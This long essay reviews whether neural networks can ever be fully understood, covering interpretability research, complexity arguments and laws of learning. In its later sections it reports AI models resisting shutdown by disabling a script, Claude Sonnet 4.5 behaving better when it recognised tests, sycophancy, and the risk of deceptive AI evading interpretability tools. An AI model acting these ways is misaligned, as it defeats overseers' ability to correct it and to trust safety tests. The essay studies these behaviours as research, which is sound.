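Other sceptics say that interpretability hasn't improved AI systems. Potts gives several counterexamples, including a 2013 study that used a new way of analysing image classifiers to build a better one. But he concedes that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, its developers noticed the problem in its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible. Potts's replies mostly concern usefulness, so they bear more on (c), understanding that is good enough for particular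 uses, than on whether anyone can explain a whole network.

### From shared parts to a whole network

Even strong universality would not make a whole network understandable. Suppose a rival of the mail company in the first section trains its own spam filter, and that filter contains the same features. The rival's engineers would immediately recognise the detectors for disguised links and forged sender names, which might save them months of work. But their filter would also rely on the same tens of thousands of small regularities, and having seen each one before wouldn't help anyone hold them all in mind.

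Olah and colleagues thought that circuits research could survive if universality were false, but researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

Understanding a network's parts may not be enough to understand how they combine. In an example from Olah and colleagues, two connected neurons each have five unrelated meanings, so there are 25 possible connections to consider. A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests that researchers might find a good explanation for every small region of a network's inputs but never find one that covers them all.

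Optimists therefore also need to assume that a manageable number of parts and ways of combining them accounts for most of a network's performance. Olah and colleagues hoped that circuit motifs would keep the number manageable. Motifs are abstract patterns that recur in many circuits, such as detecting left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then merging the results. Researchers could test the assumption by counting how many new kinds of part they need as they explain more of a network's performance. If the count levels off, the optimists are probably right. If each extra percentage point of performance requires at least as many new kinds of part as the last, parts are not reused enough to support the optimists' conclusion.

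### What failure so far shows

Optimists are right that scientists have often underestimated what they could learn. Olah and colleagues point out that microscopes were neglected for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke's drawings showed what people could see with them. Amodei recalls that for decades most people thought nobody could see inside neural networks at all, a view that is no longer tenable. Potts lists fields that people once considered obscure or irrelevant, including neural networks themselves and, before modern encryption, number theory.

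These examples have a selection effect because they come from the successes people remember, such as the microscope. To estimate how often scientists come to understand a subject that looks messy, one would also have to count the subjects they studied for decades and still can't explain. Most of Potts's examples are also of subjects that turned out to be useful, which is different from a complicated object turning out to be simple.

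Sceptics make a similar mistake if they treat the lack of understanding so far as proof that understanding is impossible. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% chance that full understanding is achievable, and thinks that even if it is, there was an 80% chance that nobody would have achieved it by 2026. If it is impossible, that chance was 100%. The failure so far is therefore only 1.25 times as probable if full understanding is impossible as if it is achievable, so the forecaster should lower the estimate from 50% to about 44%.

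This evidence gets stronger with time. If the same forecaster thinks an achievable goal would have a 20% chance of still being unmet in 2050, continued failure until then should lower the original 50% probability that the goal is achievable to about 17%. Optimists who name no date never have to make this adjustment, but their claim is very hard to test. The date should depend on how much research people expect as well as how many years pass. The reader who defends Gao's essay counts an approach as promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. By that standard, a decade in which hardly anyone worked on the problem would be weak evidence against the optimists, while a few years of intensive work by AI researchers without success would be much stronger evidence.

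## The case that most of what a network knows has no short description

Someone can accept that networks contain features and circuits and still expect most of their performance to stay unexplained. Pessimists give five main reasons:

- A capable network stores more detail than anyone can hold in mind.
- Even the shortest complete description of its behaviour may be too long for people to use.
- There may be no way to predict what it will do except to run it.
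- It may rely on concepts that people don't have.
- Years of interpretability research have produced disappointing results.

The optimists' argument in the previous section depends on all of its premises, but any one of the first four reasons here could be enough to prevent full understanding, so a good reply to one does not answer the others. The reasons also overlap, so a forecaster who treats them as independent will count some of the same facts twice.

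### More detail than anyone can hold

Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons. Most adults know that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. No general principle implies these facts, so people have to learn them one at a time. Humans recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and may know megabytes about each. A network that matches human performance has to store much of this information too.

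As the first section explained, the critic who replied to Gao's essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, thinks that being certain of even one answer about a network requires all of this detail. If the engineer in the spam-filter example says that the filter blocked a message because of a disguised link, she is also making a claim about the rest of the filter's 50 million parameters.

The critic once hoped that people could give fairly reliable answers without anything like a proof, but became less optimistic because of how real networks behave. Networks compensate for parts that researchers remove, and some attention heads, called negative heads, make the rest of the network's answer less likely. Both behaviours can make an ablation test misleading. If the engineer removes the disguised-link feature and the filter still blocks the message, the link may still have caused the original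 block.

Steiner (2022), in *Take 1*, thinks the underlying problem is that "neural networks leak", meaning that many parts have weak connections to many others, and these connections matter for performance. Large flows of information account for most of the performance, smaller ones add a little, and even smaller ones add a little more. Steiner predicts that researchers could find a plausible circuit for telling dogs from cats, but that using it to make the network swap the two would be unreliable because some information would get through by other routes.

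One commenter replied that 20% of the circuits probably do 80% of the work, and that a behaviour like deception would need coordination across the network, so researchers who understood the main circuits would have a good chance of catching it. Steiner answered that very important abilities may account for only the last 0.01 bits of loss. For example, an ability might matter for one token in a thousand, and raise the probability of the correct token there from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. That would save about 10 bits on that token, or 0.01 bits per token on average. So an explanation could account for almost all of a language model's performance but leave out its ability to spot a subtle bug in a program.

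People often cope with too much detail by writing it down. Anyone can look up balloons in an encyclopedia without having memorised it. A reference work about a network could bring people much closer to (b), where they can answer any specific question given time, though it would not achieve (a), where one person can explain everything.

Looking up parts of a network like entries in an encyclopedia works best if each part makes sense by itself. An encyclopedia's entry on balloons stays true regardless of its entry on Belgium, but one part of a network can override another. A country's laws may be a closer comparison, because one statute can change the effect of another and no lawyer has read them all. Lawyers still give advice that is usually right, though they can't rule out an obscure provision that defeats it. People may be able to reach similarly reliable conclusions about a network.

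### The shortest possible description

A reference work about a network would be less useful if it had to be as long as the network. The standard measure of how short a description can be is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg writes it as K(ω) = min{|q| : U(q) = ω}, where ω is the output, U is a general-purpose computer, q is a program and |q| is its length in bits.

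A million repetitions of "01" have very low complexity, because one line of code can print them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the full list can print them. The choice of computer changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, since a program of fixed length can make one general-purpose computer imitate another.

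For a neural network, the output is what it would do on every possible input. The network is a program that produces this behaviour, so its length is an upper limit on the complexity, and the combined length of the training code and training data is another. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) notes that people can describe a network compactly by its architecture, objective and learning algorithm, but that the dataset is "undeniably non-compact". It suggests that a summary of the data's essential statistics might be enough.

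Researchers can prove that a short description exists by finding one, but in general they can't prove that none exists, because no method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every output. Legg comes closest to a general proof that powerful predictors must be complex. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence it always gets wrong by writing down the opposite of each prediction. The program that generates this sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it just runs the predictor and reverses the answer. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, so a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of roughly *n* or more.

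The theorem rules out a short program that can learn to predict everything, but a short program might still predict human writing. It therefore does not show that language models must be complex. People don't write text to defeat a particular predictor, and Legg also shows that some very simple predictors can learn extremely complex sequences.

Lillicrap and Kording rely on experience instead. They think the rules for playing Go well are heavy-tailed, meaning that the rules left out of any short list would still improve play a great deal. They also report that, as of 2019, researchers could not readily compress image classifiers to fewer than about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not understand the compressed versions either. ARC's failure to understand a network with 432 parameters also suggests that a short description may not be enough for understanding.

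Hendrycks and Hiscott point out in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the weights of advanced models take up terabytes. They doubt that anyone could describe a model's behaviour in a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, because if that were possible, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in a picture, people would have solved the problem long ago.

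This is convincing, but a paragraph is a very low limit. A hundred textbooks contain perhaps 100 megabytes of text, a hundred thousand times as much as the paragraph, and the members of a profession can collectively master them. Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning about what a summary leaves out is harder to answer. Much of a network's complexity deals with unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and it is often in these cases that the network does something dangerous.

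There may also be less to explain than a network's size suggests. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* predicts that people who understood language models in detail would find "an incredible mess" of hacks and coincidences, but also expects the mess to be inefficient. If so, a description of what the network does well could be much shorter than the network.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) offers a more general reason for hope. It argues that networks generalise to new inputs by learning structure in the world, and that this structure allows observations to be described in fewer bits than the raw data takes up. A network that generalises well must therefore have found a description shorter than its training data. But a large language model's training data is enormous, so that description could still be far too long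 for a person to understand.

The length of a description also depends on what the reader already knows. To explain a part of a network that stores facts about balloons, a researcher may only need to tell an adult that it stores what most people know about balloons. Since language models learn largely from human writing, people may be able to describe much of what the models store by referring to what people already know or have written down. This would not explain how the network uses the facts or which ones it has wrong, but it makes file size a poor guide to the length of an explanation. Measurements on small networks are a better guide.

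An incomplete explanation can also be valuable. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's view that people understand something better when they can generate more information about it from fewer memorised facts. On this view, understanding comes in degrees, so someone who finds a rule that replaces a thousand memorised cases has made progress even if a million others remain.

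### Systems that people can only run

Even a very short program can be hard to predict. A system is computationally irreducible if nobody can find out what it will do later without working through all the steps in between. The Earth's orbit is not irreducible, because astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be millions of years from now without simulating every moment until then.

Peter Park's 2022 essay *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that advanced AI systems will plausibly be irreducible, as ecosystems often are. In both, many components interact with each other and with a changing environment. Park concludes that the most efficient way to predict a complex AI agent is generally to run it in the exact environment where people will use it, and that studying its circuits won't provide a shortcut. This hardly matters for a single chatbot answer, because running the network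 is easy, but it matters more for predicting how an agent will behave over months or in situations that nobody can safely create.

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Stephen Wolfram built grids in which each cell follows one of two simple rules, then repeatedly changed the rule at a random place and kept any change that did not make the result worse. One goal was a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. The process reached the goal, but most of the solutions had no mechanism that Wolfram could identify. People can design a simple solution by putting one copy of the second rule in the right place, but random changes normally don't find it. Wolfram compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. He doubts that there can be a general explanation of how trained networks work, beyond the fact that training found something that worked.

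The experiment shows that a simple solution to a task may be no guide to how a trained system performs it. It is weaker evidence that trained systems are irreducible, because Wolfram mostly infers this from how complicated their behaviour looks. Networks that do modular addition might have looked just as complicated before researchers found their algorithm.

An irreducible system can still behave predictably on a larger scale. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this on the 256 simplest cellular automata. Each is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, with a rule that updates every cell based on its own value and its two neighbours' values. They grouped the cells into blocks, gave each block a label that discarded some of its detail, and looked for a new rule that correctly predicted the labels.

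Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld labelled each block of three cells 1 if all three cells were 1, and 0 otherwise. For every three steps of rule 146, the labels change by one step of rule 128, which is easy to predict. They found a description of this kind for 240 of the 256 automata, though it was not always simpler than the original rule. They did not know whether the other 16 had none or just needed a longer search.

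However, rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible, and the easily predicted description they found for it was trivial. It captures only the fact that a certain pattern of five cells can appear at the start but never afterwards. Rule 146 is a more interesting success, but nobody had proved it irreducible. They also limited their conclusion to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules, which doesn't describe a network with billions of different weights.

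Lillicrap and Kording have a similar doubt about comparing brains to gases. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and have short memories, but each brain cell may be unique and have a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. So even if a brain has predictable averages, they may not answer the questions people care about. Wolfram accepts that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of predictable behaviour, but he also worries that they may not be useful.

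Comments on Park's essay suggest that a rough understanding of a network is sometimes enough to make useful predictions. Someone who knew roughly how AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, worked could predict that it would win, even though nobody can predict each of its moves without running it. Another commenter thought Park's argument "proves much too much", because people successfully predict one another from their goals, habits and knowledge. Park agreed that such predictions are useful, but doubted that predictions based on a network's internals would hold up in unfamiliar environments.

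That much narrower claim threatens detailed forecasts of what an AI system will do, but not every answer about its goals or abilities. A third commenter pointed out that predictability is also a matter of degree, and that sciences differ greatly in how well their simplified models work in new conditions. Models in chemistry, for example, work well, while those in ecology work badly. Networks resemble ecosystems in complexity, but experiments on networks are as repeatable as those in chemistry.

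### Concepts that people lack

A short description doesn't help someone who can't understand its terms. Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, gives an example from particle physics, where researchers identify top quarks from the particles they decay into. Traditionally, researchers look for signs they already understand, such as evidence of another particle, the W boson. Networks that learn from simulated data, without any physical theory, do significantly better. Physicists can extract a few familiar measurements from such a network, but the network always outperforms those measurements.

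Schwartz thinks the network has a "qualitatively different way of understanding data". Physicists value symmetry and good notation because these make physics easier for humans, but a machine may have more powerful concepts that humans could never grasp, much as a cat can't learn calculus. Wolfram notes in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that a cat's brain, with about 100 million neurons, doesn't seem able to support human-like language, while a human brain, with about 100 billion, can. He suggests that a brain a thousand times larger again might do things we can't even imagine understanding.

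The top-quark result is only weak evidence that the network uses a concept no physicist could understand. Such a concept would let it outperform the familiar measurements, but so would combining thousands of small regularities, each of which a physicist could understand. The second explanation is the argument from detail again, and the gap in performance doesn't show which explanation is correct.

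People can also acquire new concepts. Schwartz mentions Feynman diagrams, which physicists draw to organise calculations about particles, as a tool that compensates for human limitations. The diagrams also show that those limitations can shift, because students now learn a way of thinking that nobody had a century ago. Amodei reports that recent interpretability papers have started to help people understand the patterns networks find in DNA and proteins. Schwartz cites Mario Krenn and colleagues, who argue that a machine that understands something should be able to pass its knowledge on to a person.

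Schwartz replies that a child and a Nobel laureate have essentially the same mental capacity, so people's success in teaching one another is weak evidence that they could learn from a machine. This is a fair warning, but the comparison with cats seems too pessimistic, because humans can follow written definitions, check examples and use computers for the hard steps, and cats can't. If a machine's concept has a fairly short definition in familiar terms, people can probably learn to use it. If its shortest definition runs to millions of pages, the obstacle is length rather than strangeness. Schwartz's argument adds most to the pessimists' case if some concepts have short definitions that people can follow line by line but never learn to think with. Experiments in which experts try to learn from machines would test this better than comparing brain sizes.

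### What the track record shows

Hendrycks and Hiscott, writing in AI Frontiers, argue that more than a decade of research has already tested the optimists' view and that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". They give a series of examples:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a network's decision. A 2020 paper found that some maps barely changed when researchers replaced the values in some of the network's layers with random ones.
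- In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, a language model. When they used a different set of sentences, the pattern disappeared.
- In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, performs one task. The parts they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
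- In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results. They had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

Hendrycks and Hiscott chose methods that had disappointed, so their list has a selection effect, as do the optimists' stories about microscopes. They also favour representation engineering, a rival approach that Hendrycks has worked on and that looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons. Representation engineering is also a way of understanding networks, so their argument is against explaining a network from its smallest parts, not against (c), understanding that is good enough for particular uses.

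Whether "roughly nonexistent" is accurate also depends on what counts as interpretability. Potts says that careful study of how networks represent word order helped make very long inputs possible. He uses the term broadly, to include any serious analysis of how networks learn and behave, so his example provides little evidence about the methods on the list.

A more cautious sceptic, in the debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, agrees that current work fails to explain much of models' performance and takes this as a sign that ambitious success is far off. But the sceptic also thinks it is hard to be confident that a new field won't work, since methods that are useless at first can improve. That seems the better reading of the record, because a saliency map that ignores what a network has learned is a bad tool, and would be just as likely to fail if the network were simple inside.

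The BERT and Chinchilla results are more informative, because in both cases an explanation that fitted one set of examples failed on another. If a network's behaviour has a short description, such exceptions should become rarer as researchers improve their explanations. If its rules are heavy-tailed, as Lillicrap and Kording believe they are in Go, each better explanation will have many exceptions of its own. Two cases aren't enough to tell which is true, especially since both explanations came from early methods. If the best new explanations kept failing in the same way, that would be much stronger evidence for the pessimists.

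## The cases for partial understanding and for general laws

Some researchers take no side in the dispute between optimists and pessimists because they no longer measure success by full understanding. Some of them pursue (c), understanding good enough for particular uses, and others pursue (d), general laws of how networks learn.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published the essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks, or working out everything they compute from their internal parts. It would instead pick problems whose solutions could make a good outcome from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) more likely. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

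Previous sections covered some of the team's reasons, such as the way networks compensate for ablated parts and the disadvantages of readable networks. The team also points out that superposition may spread one feature over several layers, and that sparse autoencoders leave an error that does not appear to be going away.

The essay adds a reason based on how people now use AI. A model working as an agent may write thousands of tokens, each chosen partly at random, and read results from software tools along the way. Even a perfect account of how the network picks one token would explain only a small part of why the agent deleted a file an hour later.

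The team thinks networks contain some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. The spam filter from the first section is similar. Researchers have made progress on the legible structure but very little on the tail. The team is willing to leave the tail unexplained, which makes sense if the faults people most need to find are in the legible structure, but nobody knows whether they are.

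The team's decision should lower a forecast that people will fully understand networks by 2035 more than a forecast that they ever will. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives special weight to the possibility that AGI is two to five years away. It would therefore drop a thirty-year project even if success were certain. After interviewing Nanda in 2025, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours wrote that the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead". The essay is milder and doesn't rule out success with enough time and investment.

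### Tasks with checkable answers

The team's main advice is to measure progress on tasks with checkable answers. It learned this from its work on sparse autoencoders in 2024, when it spent months trying to reproduce networks' activity more accurately with few active features. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say how useful a lower error was. The team learned more by trying to use the autoencoders. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the essay came out, Nanda said that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

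The essay calls these checkable tasks proxy tasks, because they stand in for goals that researchers can't test yet. For example, researchers may want to stop future models from behaving differently when people test them. They can't experiment on those models, but they can find a current model that behaves this way and try to stop the behavior. A proxy task is good if success on it would make researchers believe they were closer to the real goal.

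Proxy tasks can also test understanding directly. For example, researchers can predict that removing a suspected refusal direction will stop a model's refusals, then check. But a method can do well on a proxy task and fail at the real goal. The essay's example is a lie detector that only flags a lie when the model writes something like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test full of such admissions and still miss every lie that the model doesn't admit to in writing.

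The team also recommends starting with the simplest method. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that requesting the next one would cause the computer to shut it down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to give the shutdown priority, the model always allowed it.

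This explanation made a correct prediction, but the researchers never looked inside the network. A forecaster should decide in advance whether such cases count towards (c), because if they do, people may achieve (c) with very little knowledge of what the weights compute. The explanation may also apply only to that model, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

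### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 test

The essay's main example comes from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's 2025 report on the model, describes 100 invented scenarios designed to prompt misbehavior, such as deleting incriminating files before a compliance scan. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, took harmful actions in about 11% of them, but Sonnet 4.5 did so in none. But Sonnet 4.5 also wrote more than 80% of the time that the scenario looked like a test, so its good behavior may have been a response to signs that it was being tested.

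To find out, the researchers tried to suppress the model's recognition of tests. They gave it two short texts, one describing an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and the other describing an AI simply having a conversation with a user. They recorded the activations at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction that roughly represented "this is a test". Then they reran the scenarios while pushing the model's activations in the opposite direction at every token.

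They prepared 14 directions, four from pairs of texts like this one and ten from sparse autoencoder features, such as one for fake or suspicious content. Suppressing any of the directions they tried made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing the most effective direction raised the rate of harmful actions to 8–9%, while most of the others gave rates between 0% and 5%. The researchers also pushed the model along ten random features to check whether any disturbance would make it misbehave. This caused no harmful actions.

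The results don't fully support the essay's conclusion that the tests were measuring recognition of tests rather than good behaviour. The 8–9% figure is the highest of many, so a repeat of the experiment might well give a lower one. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised harmful actions from zero to only a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. On a set about financial crimes, harmful actions stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that its behaviour had also really improved.

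Anthropic could not rule out that some directions mixed recognition of tests with something closer to ethics, although the pairs of texts did not mention good or bad conduct. Its researchers also did not know how recognising a test changed the model's behaviour. The model might have been deceiving them strategically, or recognising a test might simply have reminded it of its principles.

Nanda says that the field's long effort to reverse-engineer networks was basically useless here, and that what worked was subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another. This slightly understates the role of sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's researchers used one to find that features for fake content had become more active during training. In a separate experiment with longer conversations, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature was one of two interventions that increased several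 kinds of concerning behaviour. Neither the subtraction nor the autoencoder required anything close to a full explanation of the model.

The example is strong evidence for (c), because researchers used a commercial model's internal activity to find a weakness in its safety tests. It is almost no evidence for (a), one person explaining all of a network's performance, because the researchers could have found a useful direction however complicated the rest of the network was.

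### Useful tools that nobody can fully rely on

In May 2025, seven months before the essay, Nanda argued that interpretability would probably never provide highly reliable protection against an AI far more intelligent than people. He was criticising a view he had once held, that people should look for the truth in a deceptive AI's internal activity because the AI would find that much harder to fake than its statements.

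Nanda replied that this argument holds behavioural tests to a higher standard than interpretability. Tools for reading networks also miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers to check them against. An AI might learn to arrange its activity so that the tools can't read it. Showing that a network contains no deception is especially hard, because researchers would have to know how much of the network they needed to understand, and 99% might not be enough. Finding evidence of deception is easier, since it would take only one well-tested example.

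Nanda suggested a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. He expected neither interpretability nor behavioural tests to meet it without a major breakthrough. But he said he was not very confident, because he couldn't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

Nanda therefore recommends using several imperfect methods together. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and an interpretability tool misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent, only 3% of dangerous models get past both. If the tool misses every model that the tests miss, 10% get past both. So even a mediocre tool can be very valuable if its mistakes differ from those of other methods, but in both cases the combination catches far fewer than 99.9% of dangerous models.

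This should make a forecaster more cautious about questions with words like "guarantee" or "rule out". It gives much less reason to doubt that developers will find the tools worth using.

### Whether usefulness crowds out science

Some researchers think the pragmatic approach abandons fundamental science. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, argues against it with a story about Venetian glass. By 1600, glassmakers on the island of Murano were grinding lenses for spectacles. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to build a better telescope and showed the Venetian Senate ships still fifty miles away, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he turned the telescope to the sky, where there was nothing of practical use to see, and found moons around Jupiter. Bau thinks AI gives people a second example of intelligence to study, and that they should use it to ask what thinking is.

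A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long worked on the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and added this context. The corrected story supports Nanda's team almost as well as it supports Bau, since the moons of Jupiter gave Galileo evidence in an existing dispute about whether the Earth was the centre of everything. The story is also subject to a selection effect, because people rarely tell stories about curious researchers who found nothing.

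A commenter on the pragmatic essay generalized the objection, arguing that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will matter. On this view, Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its likely benefits within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller, more practical steps. Both could be right, since a few breakthroughs may matter more than all the small steps between them.

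*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, warns that if funders and reviewers judge methods mainly by whether they beat alternatives that ignore a network's internals, researchers will keep the ones that do, whether or not anyone learns how the network works. Anthropic's experiment shows how this could happen, because suppressing test recognition was useful even though its mechanism remained unknown.

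Nanda's team acknowledges that it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on making AI safe. It also accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and says some of the field should pursue it. But it thinks too many researchers already choose such work because they enjoy it. It advises researchers to explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, then look for a task that would show whether their findings are real. They can continue exploring if they see signs of progress.

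Two weeks is much shorter than the thousands of hours that Chris Olah's team spent studying one image classifier, though that team would presumably have seen enough progress by then to carry on. The dispute also affects how forecasters should interpret the next few years. If most researchers follow the team's advice, fewer will attempt full understanding, so slow progress towards it will be weaker evidence that it is impossible.

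### Laws of learning

Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will do for neural networks what the gas laws do for gases. In their April 2026 paper, they give five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

- Theorists can solve the equations of training exactly for some simplified networks.
- Very large networks can be easier to describe than small ones. As the number of neurons in each layer approaches infinity, theorists can describe the whole population of neurons and ignore individual ones.
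- Some broad quantities follow simple laws. For example, a network's loss falls predictably as its size, its training data or the amount of computation increases.
- Theorists increasingly understand the settings that developers choose before training, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. Developers can now tune some of these on a small network and use them in a much larger one.
- Different systems often behave alike. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

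The simplest solvable case has only two weights. The network multiplies its input *x* by *a*, then multiplies the result by *b*, so its output is *abx*. Suppose the right output is *sx*, where *s* is the strength of the pattern that the network has to learn. If the inputs have an average square of 1 and the loss is half the average squared error, the loss is ½(*s* − *ab*)². Training changes each weight at a rate given by the slope of the loss:

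d*a*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *ab*)

d*b*/d*t* = *a*(*s* − *ab*)

If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and their product *u* = *ab* follows the equation

d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*).

The same equation describes a population that grows until it runs out of room. Learning is slow while *u* is small, then speeds up, then levels off as *u* approaches *s*. If *u* starts at *u*₀, the network takes a time of ln(*s*/*u*₀ − 1)/(2*s*) to learn half the pattern. With *u*₀ = 0.001, this is about 1.0 units of time for a pattern of strength 4 and about 3.5 for a pattern of strength 1. When a network has learned half of the strong pattern, it has learned less than 1% of the weak one.

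This happens because there are two weights in a row. A network with a single weight *w* would follow d*w*/d*t* = *s* − *w*. Starting from zero, *w* would reach half its final value after about 0.7 units of time, however strong the pattern was.

In 2014 Saxe and colleagues showed that the equations for much larger networks of this type, called deep linear networks, split into many separate equations like the one for *u* if the inputs and starting weights meet certain conditions. Such a network learns its patterns one after another, strongest first. Simon and colleagues note that ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complicated ones. But a deep linear network can only multiply its inputs by fixed numbers and add up the results, so the mathematics doesn't cover the more complicated rules that make ordinary networks useful.

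### Predicting a scaling law

The best-known laws for realistic networks are scaling laws, which are usually power laws. Suppose the part of a language model's loss that training can remove is proportional to *D*^(−0.1), where *D* is the amount of training text. Each tenfold increase in text then reduces that part by about 21%. Developers use such laws to decide how large a model to train and how much text to train it on.

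Researchers found these laws by measurement, and Simon and colleagues say that nobody yet knows why they hold or what determines the exponent (0.1 in this example). *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes a popular suggestion that they come from power laws already in the data, such as Zipf's law for word frequencies.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, tested a precise version of this idea. They measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with more preceding text. From these measurements, without adjusting any number to fit the results, they calculated the scaling-law exponent for models limited by their amount of training text. Their predictions closely matched the results from language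 models they trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles.

It makes sense that these two measurements would matter. Distant tokens are only weakly correlated, so a network needs a lot of text to tell a real connection from chance. More text lets it use tokens further back, and the second measurement shows how much those tokens help.

A prediction with no adjustable parameters is much better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, so it should raise a forecast for (d), though not to near certainty. Cagnetta and colleagues used two fairly small text datasets, and their formula doesn't cover the effect of network size. Two months later, Simon and colleagues still listed predicting exponents in general as an open problem.

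### What laws would leave unexplained

Simon and colleagues compare their approach to the use of the Reynolds number, which combines the speed, density and viscosity of a fluid with the width of its pipe. Engineers use it to predict whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent, even though they can't calculate the path of every swirl.

With a complete learning mechanics, the mail company's engineers might be able to work out the best training settings for their spam filter, and perhaps which patterns it would learn first, but not why it blocked a particular invoice. Simon and colleagues accept this limit and describe their theory as "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own".

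The limit also matters for safety. As Steiner pointed out, some important abilities barely affect a language model's total loss, so a law could predict that loss almost perfectly without showing whether the model had one of them. Two models could even have the same loss and behave differently on the few inputs that matter most.

Laws might still help indirectly. Simon and colleagues want to establish when features correspond to directions, when researchers can locate a circuit in a particular part of a network, and when large computations are made of smaller ones. Mechanistic interpretability relies on such assumptions, so knowing when they fail would prevent wasted work. Simon and colleagues place interpretability between their "physics" and a "psychology" that studies models' abilities, personalities and goals, and they think people will need all three.

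### Replies to those who doubt a theory is possible

Researchers have worked on the theory of neural networks for decades without producing a satisfactory one. Simon and colleagues reply that today's large networks are recent and give theorists far more to measure, and that many more people now work on the problem. They also point out that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. This is a fair answer to the claim that the lack of a theory proves none exists, but it gives no positive reason to expect one.

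Other sceptics think that networks simple enough to solve are too different from large language models. Simon and colleagues agree that building up to language models will be slow, but say that theories of small pieces are already useful, for instance in choosing training settings. Others want a theory of data rather than of learning, and Simon and colleagues answer that people need both. Cagnetta and colleagues' result supports this answer, because it connects a property of the text to the speed of learning.

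Some people also ask why humans should bother with theory if AI will soon understand itself. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is useful now, that humans will probably work alongside AI for a while, and that people overseeing AI will need a theory they can read. *Quick Paper Review*, a sceptical response from April 2026, finds this their weakest answer, largely because the reviewer doubts that present theory is very useful. The reviewer also argues that the paper makes a case for investing in the field, which is a weaker claim than its title, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. The reviewer became slightly more optimistic about the theory after reading more of the work the paper cites.

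### What to expect by the end of 2031

Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within a decade, and Nanda's team wants results on a similar timescale. Neither group has published forecasts for the next five years, but their arguments suggest different results.

If the pragmatic view is right, auditors who can use a model's internal activity will find many more planted faults than auditors who can't, but researchers will still be unable to explain the long tail. Optimists about full understanding would also expect the audits to succeed, but they would expect the unexplained part to shrink steadily.

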